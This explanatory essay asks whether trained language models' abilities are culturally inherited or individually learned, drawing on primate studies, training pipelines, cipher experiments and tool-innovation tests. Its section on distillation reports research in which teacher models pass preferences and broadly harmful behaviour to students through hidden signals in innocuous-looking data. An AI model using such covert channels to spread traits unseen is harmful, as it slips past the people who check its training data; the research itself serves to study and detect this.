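# Culturally inherited and individually learned capacities in trained AI models

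## What do "culturally inherited" and "individually learned" mean?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. It acquires nearly all its abilities through training on a very large body of writing, rather than having them programmed by hand. Current models translate, write software, calculate and prove theorems. People worked out how to do most of these things long ago and wrote a great deal about them, so a model may have learned methods that other people devised, as a schoolchild learns long division. But training also involves generalising from examples and, in its later stages, a lot of practice, and a model may have developed some of its abilities that way.

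A capacity is culturally inherited if the learner has it because others worked it out and passed it on. It is individually learned if the learner works it out from its own trials, observations or inferences. The distinction comes from research on humans and other animals, and researchers in that field have argued for decades about how to draw it.

### Learning from others and learning alone

*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) defines social learning as acquiring information by observing or interacting with other members of one's species, or with the products of their actions. Because the definition includes products, someone who learns to bake from a cookbook is learning socially, even alone in the kitchen. Individual learning covers the rest: exploration, trial and error, and conclusions the learner draws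 from its own observations.

Most learning mixes the two, so it helps to ask which information the learner got from others and which it worked out alone. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (Tennie, Snyder and Planer, 2025) sorts social learning by what an animal learns from others: where to go (know-where), which objects deserve attention (know-what), or how to carry out an action (know-how). If a young ape follows its mother to a pile of stones and then discovers by trial and error what stones can do, it has acquired its know-where socially and its know-how individually.

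Learners can also copy know-how more or less closely. The commentary *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* contrasts imitators, who closely reproduce another's actions and strategies, with emulators, who watch what happens to the tool and the object and devise their own way of getting the same result. Chimpanzees tend to emulate, while humans copy in much finer detail, including steps whose purpose they don't understand.

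In their 1993 paper *Cultural Learning*, the psychologists Michael Tomasello, Ann Kruger and Hilary Ratner used that term only for cases in which the learner takes up the other person's point of view. They described three forms. In imitative learning, the learner reproduces what someone does and understands what that person is trying to achieve. In instructed learning, the learner takes in a teacher's directions and later uses them to guide its own behaviour. In collaborative learning, peers work together to find an answer none of them knew and each learns it, so on this account cultural learning can produce knowledge as well as pass it on.

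Tomasello also gave the field its best-known metaphor, the ratchet, which lets a wheel turn forward but stops it from slipping back. Faithful copying and teaching similarly preserve an improvement to a technique until somebody improves on it again. For example, an astronomer who inherits a table of eclipses can spend a career correcting it instead of starting it. Researchers call the outcome cumulative culture, in which changes accumulate over generations and performance gets better. Eventually it includes things that no single person could have invented in a lifetime, such as languages and most technology. Tennie, Snyder and Planer call this "supraindividual" know-how.

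### Latent solutions and the island test

When a whole group does something the same way and its neighbours don't, that difference alone doesn't prove that the group's members copied each other. Chimpanzee nut-cracking looks like a clear case of copying. Chimpanzees across their range in Africa have access to nuts and to stones or pieces of wood to hit them with, yet almost all the communities that crack nuts live in West Africa, and a river separates them from communities that don't.

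Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello proposed another explanation in 2009, the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis. A latent solution is a behaviour that an individual can reinvent without copying it, even if others around it also show it. They proposed that ape cultures consist largely or wholly of such behaviours. Other apes still matter a great deal, because a young ape that sees them handling stones and nuts is drawn to those objects. This affects how common the behaviour becomes in the group, but each ape works out how to perform the action for itself.

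*The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a variation on the telephone game. In the ordinary game, players whisper a sentence down a line and it gets garbled. In the variation, each player only taps the next one on the shoulder, and a separate whisperer behind each player supplies the sentence. The players end up with nearly the same sentence, a more uniform result than in the ordinary game, even though none of them copied it from another player. Similarity across a group is therefore poor evidence that its members copied one another.

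For nut-cracking, Tennie and colleagues cite a report of the behaviour in Cameroon, 1,700 kilometres from the West African communities (though the observation was indirect), and captive primates that took it up, probably without a chance to see it done. They also cite 4,300-year-old nut-cracking materials, excavated at a chimpanzee site, that imply the same technique as today's. If generations of chimpanzees had copied one another, copying errors alone should have made the technique drift. Tennie and colleagues admit that this argument is suggestive at best, since Neanderthals made a bone tool that people still use in much the same form, probably because it is hard to improve.

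*The Island Test for Cumulative Culture in the Paleolithic* (Tennie, Braun and colleagues, 2016) offers a thought experiment for telling a latent solution from a behaviour that depends on copying. It builds on a scenario of Tomasello's. A child of early stone toolmakers is raised alone on an island, with all the raw material and motivation it could need. If the child ends up making the same tools as its parents, the behaviour "fails the Island Test for cumulative culture" and counts as a latent solution, because the child did not have to copy it. Making a spear-thrower or writing a sonnet would presumably pass, since a child raised alone would be unlikely to do either.

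Nobody can test this by raising a human infant alone, because the infant would die, and one that somehow survived would hardly be a normal member of its species. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* (Bandini, Reeves and colleagues, 2021) reports that Tomasello saw this difficulty, and that in his own version of the test a whole cohort of children grows up together, "magically kept alive". Researchers approximate the test by studying captive animals that have never seen the behaviour, or populations that have had no contact with each other. Another clue is whether a form that has vanished later returns. Stone handaxes of a familiar type appear in the Bose Basin in China after a long absence from the region, possibly because suitable stone had become available. By contrast, if humanity lost the computer and reinvented it after hundreds of generations, the new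 machine would probably look quite different.

Bandini and colleagues stress that genes, surroundings and sometimes complex thinking all contribute to latent solutions, so they are not instincts. The hypothesis excludes only a need to copy the behaviour's form. The test's result also depends on the learner. Tennie, Snyder and Planer think an early handaxe was out of reach for *Sahelanthropus*, an ape-like creature of around seven million years ago, but perhaps within reach of some populations of *Homo erectus*. Finally, the test concerns what an individual *could* do, not how it actually learned. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that people learn many customs from others that any of them could have invented. A person who copied such a custom has still inherited it in the plain historical sense.

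### The puzzle box

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis came from experiments in which primatologist Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees in Guinea everything they needed to crack nuts. According to the University of Zurich's *Cracking Chimpanzee Culture* (2022), the researchers set out oil palm nuts and stones, then added a palm fruit, then placed opened nuts on the stones, and finally tried an easier kind of nut. Over more than a year, 35 parties of chimpanzees visited and 11 inspected the items closely, but none cracked a nut. Koops concluded that chimpanzees need someone to learn from.

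Defenders of the hypothesis replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts. They didn't eat the ones the researchers had already opened, so they may have had no reason to find out how to open the others. The experiment also had no demonstrator, so it could not show that watching would have helped.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues designed their study to address both gaps. The team included Call, who had helped propose the hypothesis. They worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia and gave each group a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it against a spring, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer, and let the drawer go back in. About 75 balls lay around each box. In three months of trying, no chimpanzee worked the drawer successfully, though each group once tore the lid off and took the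 peanuts, which shows that they were motivated. The boxes then stayed in place for another eight months with only occasional checks, and no ball turned up inside either box.

The researchers next trained one female from each group in private, over eight daily sessions of about twenty minutes, and let the groups watch the two females solve the box. Within two months, 14 other chimpanzees had learned to solve it, all after seeing at least nine successful attempts. Individual results varied widely. A chimpanzee named Rachel saw nine successful attempts and went on to solve the box 926 times, while Renate, in the same group, saw 406 and never solved it.

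To check that watching made the difference, the team tested whether the order in which animals learned followed the record of who had watched whom. In their model, an animal's learning rate equals the baseline rate for learning alone multiplied by (1 + *s* × *n*), where *n* is the number of solutions the animal has seen and *s* is the strength of the social effect. The team estimated *s* to be at least 0.461, which means an animal that had seen ten solutions would learn at least 5.61 times as fast as a comparable animal that had seen none. The estimated share of learning events due to social transmission ranges from 18.5% to 100%, so there is good evidence that watching helped, but how much it helped is very uncertain.

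Researchers disagree about whether this refutes the hypothesis. Frans de Waal, a primatologist at Emory University who took no part in the study, hoped the debate "is now over", as reported in Scientific American's *Scientists Thought Only Humans Learn Complex Behaviors from Others. They Were Wrong*. Van Leeuwen was more careful, and called it "only one study" in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*. Tennie, Snyder and Planer, writing a year later, still hold that apes "rarely, if ever" spontaneously learn from others know-how that no individual could realistically invent. They attribute ape traditions to know-where and know-what, together with trial and error and the triggering of know-how that the observer could have reached anyway. The puzzle box result can be read that way, since a chimpanzee beside the trained female may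 have learned only that the balls and the hole in the drawer were worth attention, and then found the movements for itself. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think the animals did pick up know-how, but they concede that follow-up studies will have to establish which kind of information the chimpanzees used.

Experiments of this sort also can't show that a solution is beyond a species. The failure of 66 animals over three months suggests that the solution is hard to invent, but a longer wait or a luckier animal might have produced it.

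The effect also occurs in bumblebees, not just apes. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box in which they had to push one tab aside before they could move another and reach sugar. Untrained bees never managed this alone, but five of the fifteen that spent time with a trained demonstrator did. If bumblebees can learn from each other something they fail to invent, that ability alone is evidently not enough to start a ratchet.

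### How a language model is made

A language model's developer controls what information goes in and when, at least in principle, so we can examine each stage of the model's development to see what information enters and whether people produced it. By contrast, nobody has a full record of what a chimpanzee saw before an experiment began.

Training starts with the corpus, a fixed body of text, code and other data. Developers assemble it from sources such as web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, then remove duplicates and junk and decide how much weight each kind of material gets. People wrote most of it, but some consists of measurements and logs that instruments recorded. A growing part is text by earlier models, which developers add on purpose or collect from the web by accident. Those models were themselves trained largely on human writing.

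Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest stage. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. At each position in a text, the function takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program calculates which direction to move each weight to make the penalty slightly smaller, moves it a tiny amount that way, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

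Apart from the designers' choices about the function and the training procedure, the corpus is the only source of information at this stage. The model has access to what people wrote but no contact with the writers. No one directly builds a rule of grammar or a method of addition into the model. A textbook in the corpus may state the method, but the weights may or may not come to implement it. Training rewards only better prediction, whether that comes from storing a passage or from a general procedure.

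When developers end pretraining, they stop changing the weights and add no new information. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the opening of a letter of complaint, it will probably write the rest of the letter, though a user might have wanted a reply.

Post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model, makes the model more useful. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, using the same next-token method. People write some of these examples, and other models write many. Developers also collect ratings from people or other models, who judge which of two answers is better, and adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. A rating conveys a human preference, or an imitation of one, but contains much less detail than a written answer.

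In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, many times. An automatic check compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. People typically choose the tasks and design the check, but the model generates the attempts itself, and a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about each. Of all the training stages, this one most resembles an animal's trial and error, with the large difference that the model has already been trained on the whole pretraining corpus.

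When people use the model after training, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. New information enters through the prompt, which includes the user's request, any attached documents and pages from web searches. People wrote most of that too. But a model that can run programs or operate equipment also receives error messages, test results and sensor readings, which come from a computer or the physical world. All this material can help the model do better at a task, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement disappears when the session ends, unless the surrounding software saves notes for next time or the developer uses the record of the session in later training.

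## What would make a model's capacity count as one or the other?

Suppose a language model multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly. It got the method from textbooks, but probably nobody has ever written down that particular product, and the model may have become reliable only after practising against an automatic check. Whether the capacity counts as inherited depends on which of these facts matters. There are at least four ways to decide:

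- The source test looks at where the information came from. A capacity is inherited if the information came from other people's work, and individually learned if it came from the model's own attempts and observations.
- The removal test looks at whether the model would still have the capacity if its training had not included the relevant human material. It is the counterpart of the island test for apes and early humans.
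- The process test looks at how the model acquired the capacity. Storing or imitating examples counts as inheritance, and working something out by inference or trial and error counts as individual learning.
- The novelty test looks at whether the capacity goes beyond anything people had worked out and recorded. If it does, the model can't have inherited all of it.

### One cipher, four answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. A shift of three turns CAT into FDW, and the reader decodes it by counting back three. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so web text contains a lot of it. A shift of two needs less counting, but according to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), rot-13 is about 60 times as common online. In one example from that paper, GPT-4,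 then OpenAI's best model, correctly decoded a rot-13 sentence as "Well, if they don't come, so be it." Given the same sentence with a shift of two, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on seven-letter words using all 25 possible alphabet shifts. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it scored zero on most shifts. When it worked letter by letter, it averaged 32%. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as the shift approached 25. A model that counts in whichever direction is shorter and sometimes miscounts would show this pattern, because a shift of *n* would take min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which would take the most steps. GPT-4 also did far better when the answer was a common word like "shrines"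 than a nonsense string like "xcbrouw".

Models that OpenAI trained to reason step by step improved on this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview, an early one, scored between 47% and 92% depending on how likely the answer was as a piece of text. It handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was likely, but did better at 13 when it was unlikely. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 shifts, using only likely words. On that test, the later o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, got 98.4% right, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 0.8% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

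By the source test, o3-mini's skill is mostly inherited, because the alphabet, the arithmetic and the idea of a shift cipher all came from the corpus. Practice on reasoning tasks probably helped the model carry out the steps more reliably, but it supplied little of the content.

The result of the removal test depends on what the developer removes. If the developer removed only the training texts about ciphers, a strong model could probably still decode a message from a one-sentence description of the task. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on an equivalent problem that used numbers instead of letters, so it already had the arithmetic. The skill looks like a latent solution on this narrow version of the test. If the developer also removed every text that gives the order of the alphabet, the model would have no sequence of letters to count along. Both outcomes are guesses, because none of these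 studies retrained a model without the texts.

The process test gives a mixed result for GPT-4. The jump in its accuracy at a shift of 13 points to stored material, while the decline with the number of steps points to a procedure carried out imperfectly. Prabhakar and colleagues also compared GPT-4's intermediate letters with its final answers. On 100 likely words in rot-13, the letters were wrong but the answer was right 55 times, compared with 34 times for a shift of four. They suggest that for rot-13 the model has a second, memorised route straight from the coded word to the answer. However, this evidence concerns how GPT-4 decodes a message, and the process test also depends on how it acquired that ability. A model that counts through the alphabet may have got the procedure from a tutorial or inferred it from pairs of coded and plain text.

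The method counts as inherited under the novelty test, since people credit Julius Caesar with using it. But almost certainly nobody had encoded "xcbrouw" with a shift of eight before the experiment, so a model that decodes it correctly has used a recorded method to produce an answer that was not in the record.

The same skill counts as inherited by the source test, possibly individual by the removal test, and mixed by the process test. By the novelty test, it is old or new depending on whether the method or the answer has to be new. I don't think any one test should override the others, because people want to know different things.

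Someone asking whether a developer could have built the model without certain books needs the removal test. Someone deciding whom to credit needs the source test, and someone predicting how the model will perform on an unfamiliar problem needs to know about process.

### Whose data, and what the model does with it

Arguments about language models often merge two distinctions. One concerns the evidence a model learns from, which may be material that people produced or the results of the model's own actions. The other concerns what the model does with that evidence. It may store particular cases, or it may find a rule that also covers new ones. All four combinations occur:

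| | Memorised | Generalised |
|---|---|---|
| From human data | Reciting a famous poem | Decoding a shift of eight after training on text that mostly covers shifts of three and thirteen |
| From the model's own experience | Replaying a sequence of moves that won an earlier practice game | Finding a good move in a position that never came up in practice |

AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games, is a good example of generalising from experience. Most of the disagreement about language models concerns generalising from human data. A rule that a model extracts from human text isn't a copy of any passage, but the model didn't discover it by acting on the world either.

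*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares language models with "Blockhead", a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead passes for an intelligent adult by looking up answers that a huge team prepared in advance. The paper argues that language models are more than Blockheads because they can blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new outputs. If this is right, models often generalise, but they still do so from evidence that humans produced.

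Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, instead distinguish the two by the source of the knowledge. In their terms, a learner imitates when it extracts knowledge that already exists in other people's minds, and innovates when it extracts knowledge from the external world. By this definition, a model that writes a grammatical sentence nobody has written before is still imitating. This doesn't conflict with Millière and Buckner, since a model can generalise very well and have only human data to generalise from.

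To classify a capacity, it helps to ask whether the people who wrote the training text already had it. If a tutorial states the rule for decoding a cipher, a model that learns the rule from it has inherited what others worked out, however much its weights had to change. A model can also inherit skills that people have but can't explain. Most English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball" without ever having learned a rule about it, and a model that picks up the habit from their sentences has inherited it. But if a model finds a pattern across thousands of chemistry papers that no chemist had noticed, it made the inference itself, although it inherited the evidence.

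### Which learner?

The answer also depends on what we treat as the equivalent of an individual animal. One candidate is the training run, from random weights to finished model. On this view, pretraining is social learning, because the model learns from what others have produced, and reinforcement learning is individual practice.

Another candidate is the trained model that people use. Developers run many copies of it, all starting with the same weights. A copy has practised nothing when it starts work, so it inherits even the skills that came from trial and error during training, much as a newborn animal benefits from selection among its ancestors.

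The third candidate is a single conversation. On this view, everything in the weights is background, and the learner acquires only what it takes from the prompt, including error messages and test results. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a rough calculation to support treating this as a separate kind of learning. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token of its pretraining text. Its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token of a prompt, around 35 million times as much. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. However, the calculation compares only storage space, and a model may learn much less from a prompt than the space allows.

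The training run is the most useful thing to count as "the model" when asking where a capacity came from, because it includes every stage at which information entered. But the claim that "the model learned this itself" can be true of the run without being true of the copy that someone is talking to.

### School, culture or evolution?

A public disagreement about pretraining in autumn 2025 centred on this choice of learner. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that language models learn from "training data" rather than from experience. In his view, their data consist of situations and what a person did in them, whereas an animal does something and sees what happens. Patel asked whether school is also training data. Sutton answered that squirrels don't go to school, and that formal schooling is an exception on which nobody should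 base a theory of learning.

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, his reply to the interview, Karpathy (2025) points out another weakness in the comparison with school. Pretraining pushes the model towards each token the writer used, whereas a teacher very rarely controls a pupil's movements that closely. He thinks a closer equivalent of human learning would be to put a problem and a worked solution in the prompt, let the model make its own attempt, and reward it if its answer is correct.

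Patel also suggested cultural transmission as a comparison, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic can reason out from scratch how to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat without being poisoned, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called cultural transmission a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. The comparison suits the training corpus, which is largely what earlier generations worked out, better than it suits the model. A child who copies a hunter already has senses, a working body and a brain that is good at learning, while a model starts pretraining with random weights.

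Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution. A zebra can run within a few dozen minutes of birth, and he argues that it can't have learned this from scratch, so evolution must have given its brain a powerful starting point. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on documents from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he wrote, meaning that it gets a model to the point where reinforcement learning can work.

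In their October conversation, Patel objected that evolution doesn't supply knowledge. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide an algorithm for learning, while pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining gives a model knowledge but also builds internal procedures, including the ones that let it learn from its prompt. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core".

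Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution is about the role pretraining plays. Even if the comparison is right, a base model's abilities are culturally inherited by the source test, not innate like a zebra's running, because people worked out most of what is in the corpus and wrote it down. Genes got their contents through mutation and selection, without anyone working them out.

### Causes without shares

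If a capacity depends on both pretraining and practice, it may be impossible to say how much of it is due to each. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974 and reprinted in 2006. He argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign separate quantities to them for a single result. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, an observer can count the bricks to measure what each contributed. But if one of them only makes the mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would say nothing sensible about who contributed more.

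Researchers commonly respond by studying differences instead. They use a statistical method called analysis of variance to estimate what share of the *variation* in height across a population goes with variation in genes. Lewontin objected that this share describes a particular population at a particular time. Even when all the variation in a trait is genetic in today's population, a simple change of environment can alter the trait completely, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism. Similarly, if a laboratory compares ten models that share a corpus and differ only in how much they practised, all the variation in their scores will come from practice, even if they would all be useless without the corpus.

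Lewontin thought researchers should study what he called the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of causes. Here is an invented one for a model's score on a mathematics test:

| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| No corpus | 0 | 0 |
| Corpus | 20 | 80 |

The zero for practice alone is realistic for hard tasks. Karpathy told Patel about an early OpenAI project in which an agent tried to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It had no language model to build on, so it stumbled around and earned rewards too rarely to learn from them.

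Removing practice lowers the model's score by 60 points, and removing the corpus lowers it by 80. These losses can't be shares of the score, because they add up to 140 and the model scored only 80. Both losses include the 60 points that appear only when the model has both practice and the corpus. If the scores had been 0 with neither, 20 with practice alone, 30 with the corpus alone and 50 with both, practice would add 20 points and the corpus 30, whether or not the model had the other, and everyone could agree on the shares. Lewontin accepted that effects can add in this way, but thought researchers assumed it far too readily.

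Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint gain, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, and gives each factor the average of what it added:

Corpus: ½ × [(20 − 0) + (80 − 0)] = 50

Practice: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (80 − 20)] = 30

The shares now add up to 80. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always divides the whole total, gives interchangeable factors equal shares, gives nothing to a factor that never makes a difference, and, when two games are added together, gives each factor the sum of its shares in the two games. If one company had supplied the corpus and another the practice tasks, they might well agree to split the income this way.

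As a statement about causes, though, the split of 50 points for the corpus and 30 for practice is a convention. It depends on giving each factor half of the 60 joint points, and nothing in the training process corresponds to that equal division. Crediting each stage with what it added at the time gives 20 and 60, which fits the table equally well. The Shapley split also depends on how the factors are listed. Suppose the corpus consists of mathematics texts and general texts, and the model scores zero unless it has both. If these are listed as separate factors, each set of texts gets 30 points and practice gets 20. The corpus's total then rises from 50 to 60, although the training and the scores are unchanged.

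The table itself remains factual. It supports claims such as "without practice this model would have scored 20", which are the claims a developer would need when deciding what to change.

### When the teacher is another model

Besides learning from people and from their own activity, models can learn from text that other models wrote. In this method, called distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. If the teacher explains long division, the student indirectly inherits a human method. But if the teacher found a new method through its own practice, the student would inherit a capacity that no person ever had. The teacher would have learned it individually and the student would have inherited it, much as the puzzle-box chimpanzees may have picked up know-how from their trained companion.

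Models can also pass traits to other models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a teacher model that preferred owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, although a reader would find nothing about owls in them. The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in 2026, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can spread the same way.

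The numbers contain a trace of the teacher's preference, but not in their meaning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that found the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. When researchers excluded those tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

It is unclear how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in openly available models. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the standing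 instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without any. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it vanished when the team trained all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may not explain the original results with OpenAI's models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different base models if the teacher's answers cover a broad enough range of subjects.

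Students don't always copy a teacher's trait exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students also shifted towards colours related to the teacher's preferred one, sometimes more than towards that colour itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that the usual experiments can't show whether the student of an owl-loving teacher has acquired a liking for owls or only the concept of them.

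A preference for owls may therefore be closer to cued reinvention than to copying. A tap on the shoulder was enough in the variation on the telephone game because each player had a whisperer with the same sentence. Two models with the same base also share a lot, and the numbers may only need to nudge the student towards something it could already do. That explanation works less well for capacities. The same paper mentions research in which students learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. Those outputs are arbitrary and no human text describes them, so each student must have got the information from its teacher.

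Rewards can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student produced its own attempts and a judge model only scored them, yet the student still picked up the judge's preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. By the source test, practice scored by another model isn't purely the learner's own experience. Scoring a program by running it to see whether it works leaves much less room for this kind of transfer, although somebody still has to choose the task.

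## Do language models only pass on what people already know?

Some researchers think a language model is mainly a way for people to learn from other people, and that it's misleading to treat it as a learner in its own right. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made this case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025). They compare large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, all of which give people access to what others have found out. If they are right, it may make little sense to ask what a model learned for itself, just as it would with a library.

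### Libraries, prices and job applications

Farrell and colleagues also compare large models with markets, bureaucracies and elections, because the models do more than store text. The price of copper, for example, sums up what thousands of mines and manufacturers know about supply and demand, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. Such summaries are "lossy" because they leave out details that nobody can recover from the summary alone. On this view, a model is a lossy summary of its training text that people can search, recombine and restate. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application deals indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during post-training.

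*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) gives a more technical version, in which a language model is a probability model fitted to text and its output is a sample of the kind of text that tends to follow the prompt. This theory already allows for generalisation, because the fitting involves a lot of smoothing. The model treats different-looking passages as similar when similar text tends to follow them, so it can respond to a prompt that appears nowhere in the corpus.

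Shalizi also borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn it. Shalizi expects models to give people access to stored intellect, but not to supply any creative intelligence.

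This view has much in its favor. It explains why models tend to do best on common cases and worst on rare ones. GPT-4, for example, decoded a cipher with a shift of 13, the more common shift, better than one with a shift of 12. The view also takes account of how much human work goes into a model, including the corpus, the ratings and the prompts. It doesn't belittle the technology, either. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik told the economist Tyler Cowen that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much, whereas print changed it radically.

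### Passing on beliefs and checking them

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) contrast faithful transmission with truth-seeking. A clerk who copies every line of a harbour chart transmits it faithfully, but if a sandbank has moved since the survey, the copy will be wrong, and somebody has to measure the depth again. A truth-seeking learner infers the structure of the world that produced its data and revises its conclusions when new evidence comes in. This ultimately depends on being able to perceive the world and act on it.

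People need to learn both from others and on their own, and the two can conflict. Copying steps without understanding their purpose, called "overimitation", helps preserve complicated techniques, but a child who learns a technique that way can't easily adapt it when circumstances change.

Yiu and colleagues argue that language models serve to pass on existing information, and that nothing in their training is designed to find out what is true. Farrell and colleagues use the same idea to explain why models make things up. They say the models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generate text.

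This is a fair description of the next-token penalty, which depends on what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. But text and world are less separate than the harbour chart suggests. Part of the corpus is instrument measurements, and a model that predicts those is predicting the world. Also, when many people describe the same event independently, the event itself is often what their accounts have in common, so a model that represents it correctly will predict all of them better. During pretraining, however, the model can't collect observations that the corpus lacks.

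### Drawing a circle without a compass

Yiu and colleagues tested the contrast with problems in which the usual tool is missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot's round base can be traced, so the researchers counted choosing the teapot as innovation. In a separate "imitation" task, they asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

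On the innovation task, 42 children aged three to seven chose the functional substitute 85.2% of the time, and 30 adults chose it 95.7% of the time. The team gave the models each problem six times, once for every order of the three options. GPT-4 scored 75.9%, GPT-3.5 58.9%, Anthropic's Claude 58.2%, Google's FLAN-T5 45.7% and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 8.9%. On the association task, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, about the same as the adults' 84.9%. In the preprint, Yiu and colleagues also asked the image generator DALL-E 2 to draw such solutions. It drew familiar uses of tools reasonably well but couldn't produce the unusual ones.

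The team concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation, because the models kept choosing the associated object. This conclusion fits text-davinci-003, which scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, but not GPT-4, which chose the useful object three times out of four.

In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) repeated the experiment with 20 new problems, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. They also made it harder by offering four options, two of them associated with the missing tool. Adults averaged 88.2%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81.3% when simply asked. When told to evaluate each option before choosing, it scored 86.0%, which was not significantly different from the adults' score. GPT-3.5 scored 46.7%. So by 2024 the gap between adults and the best model on this kind of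 test had nearly closed. With nine options instead of four, though, adults led by 79.1% to 71.0%.

The models' explanations show what changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one problem, the broom is missing and the useful object is a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, and its explanation was that a wig is a hair accessory, not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it every time, on the grounds that the hair could work like bristles. On another problem, 80% of people saw that a ruler could cut a cucumber into cubes, but both models did very badly, and their explanation was that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this sort of knowledge may be hard to acquire without handling the objects.

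They also question how Yiu and colleagues interpreted the original gap. The children beat GPT-4 by 9.3 percentage points, but the adults beat the children by 10.5, and Yiu and colleagues didn't conclude that children struggle to innovate.

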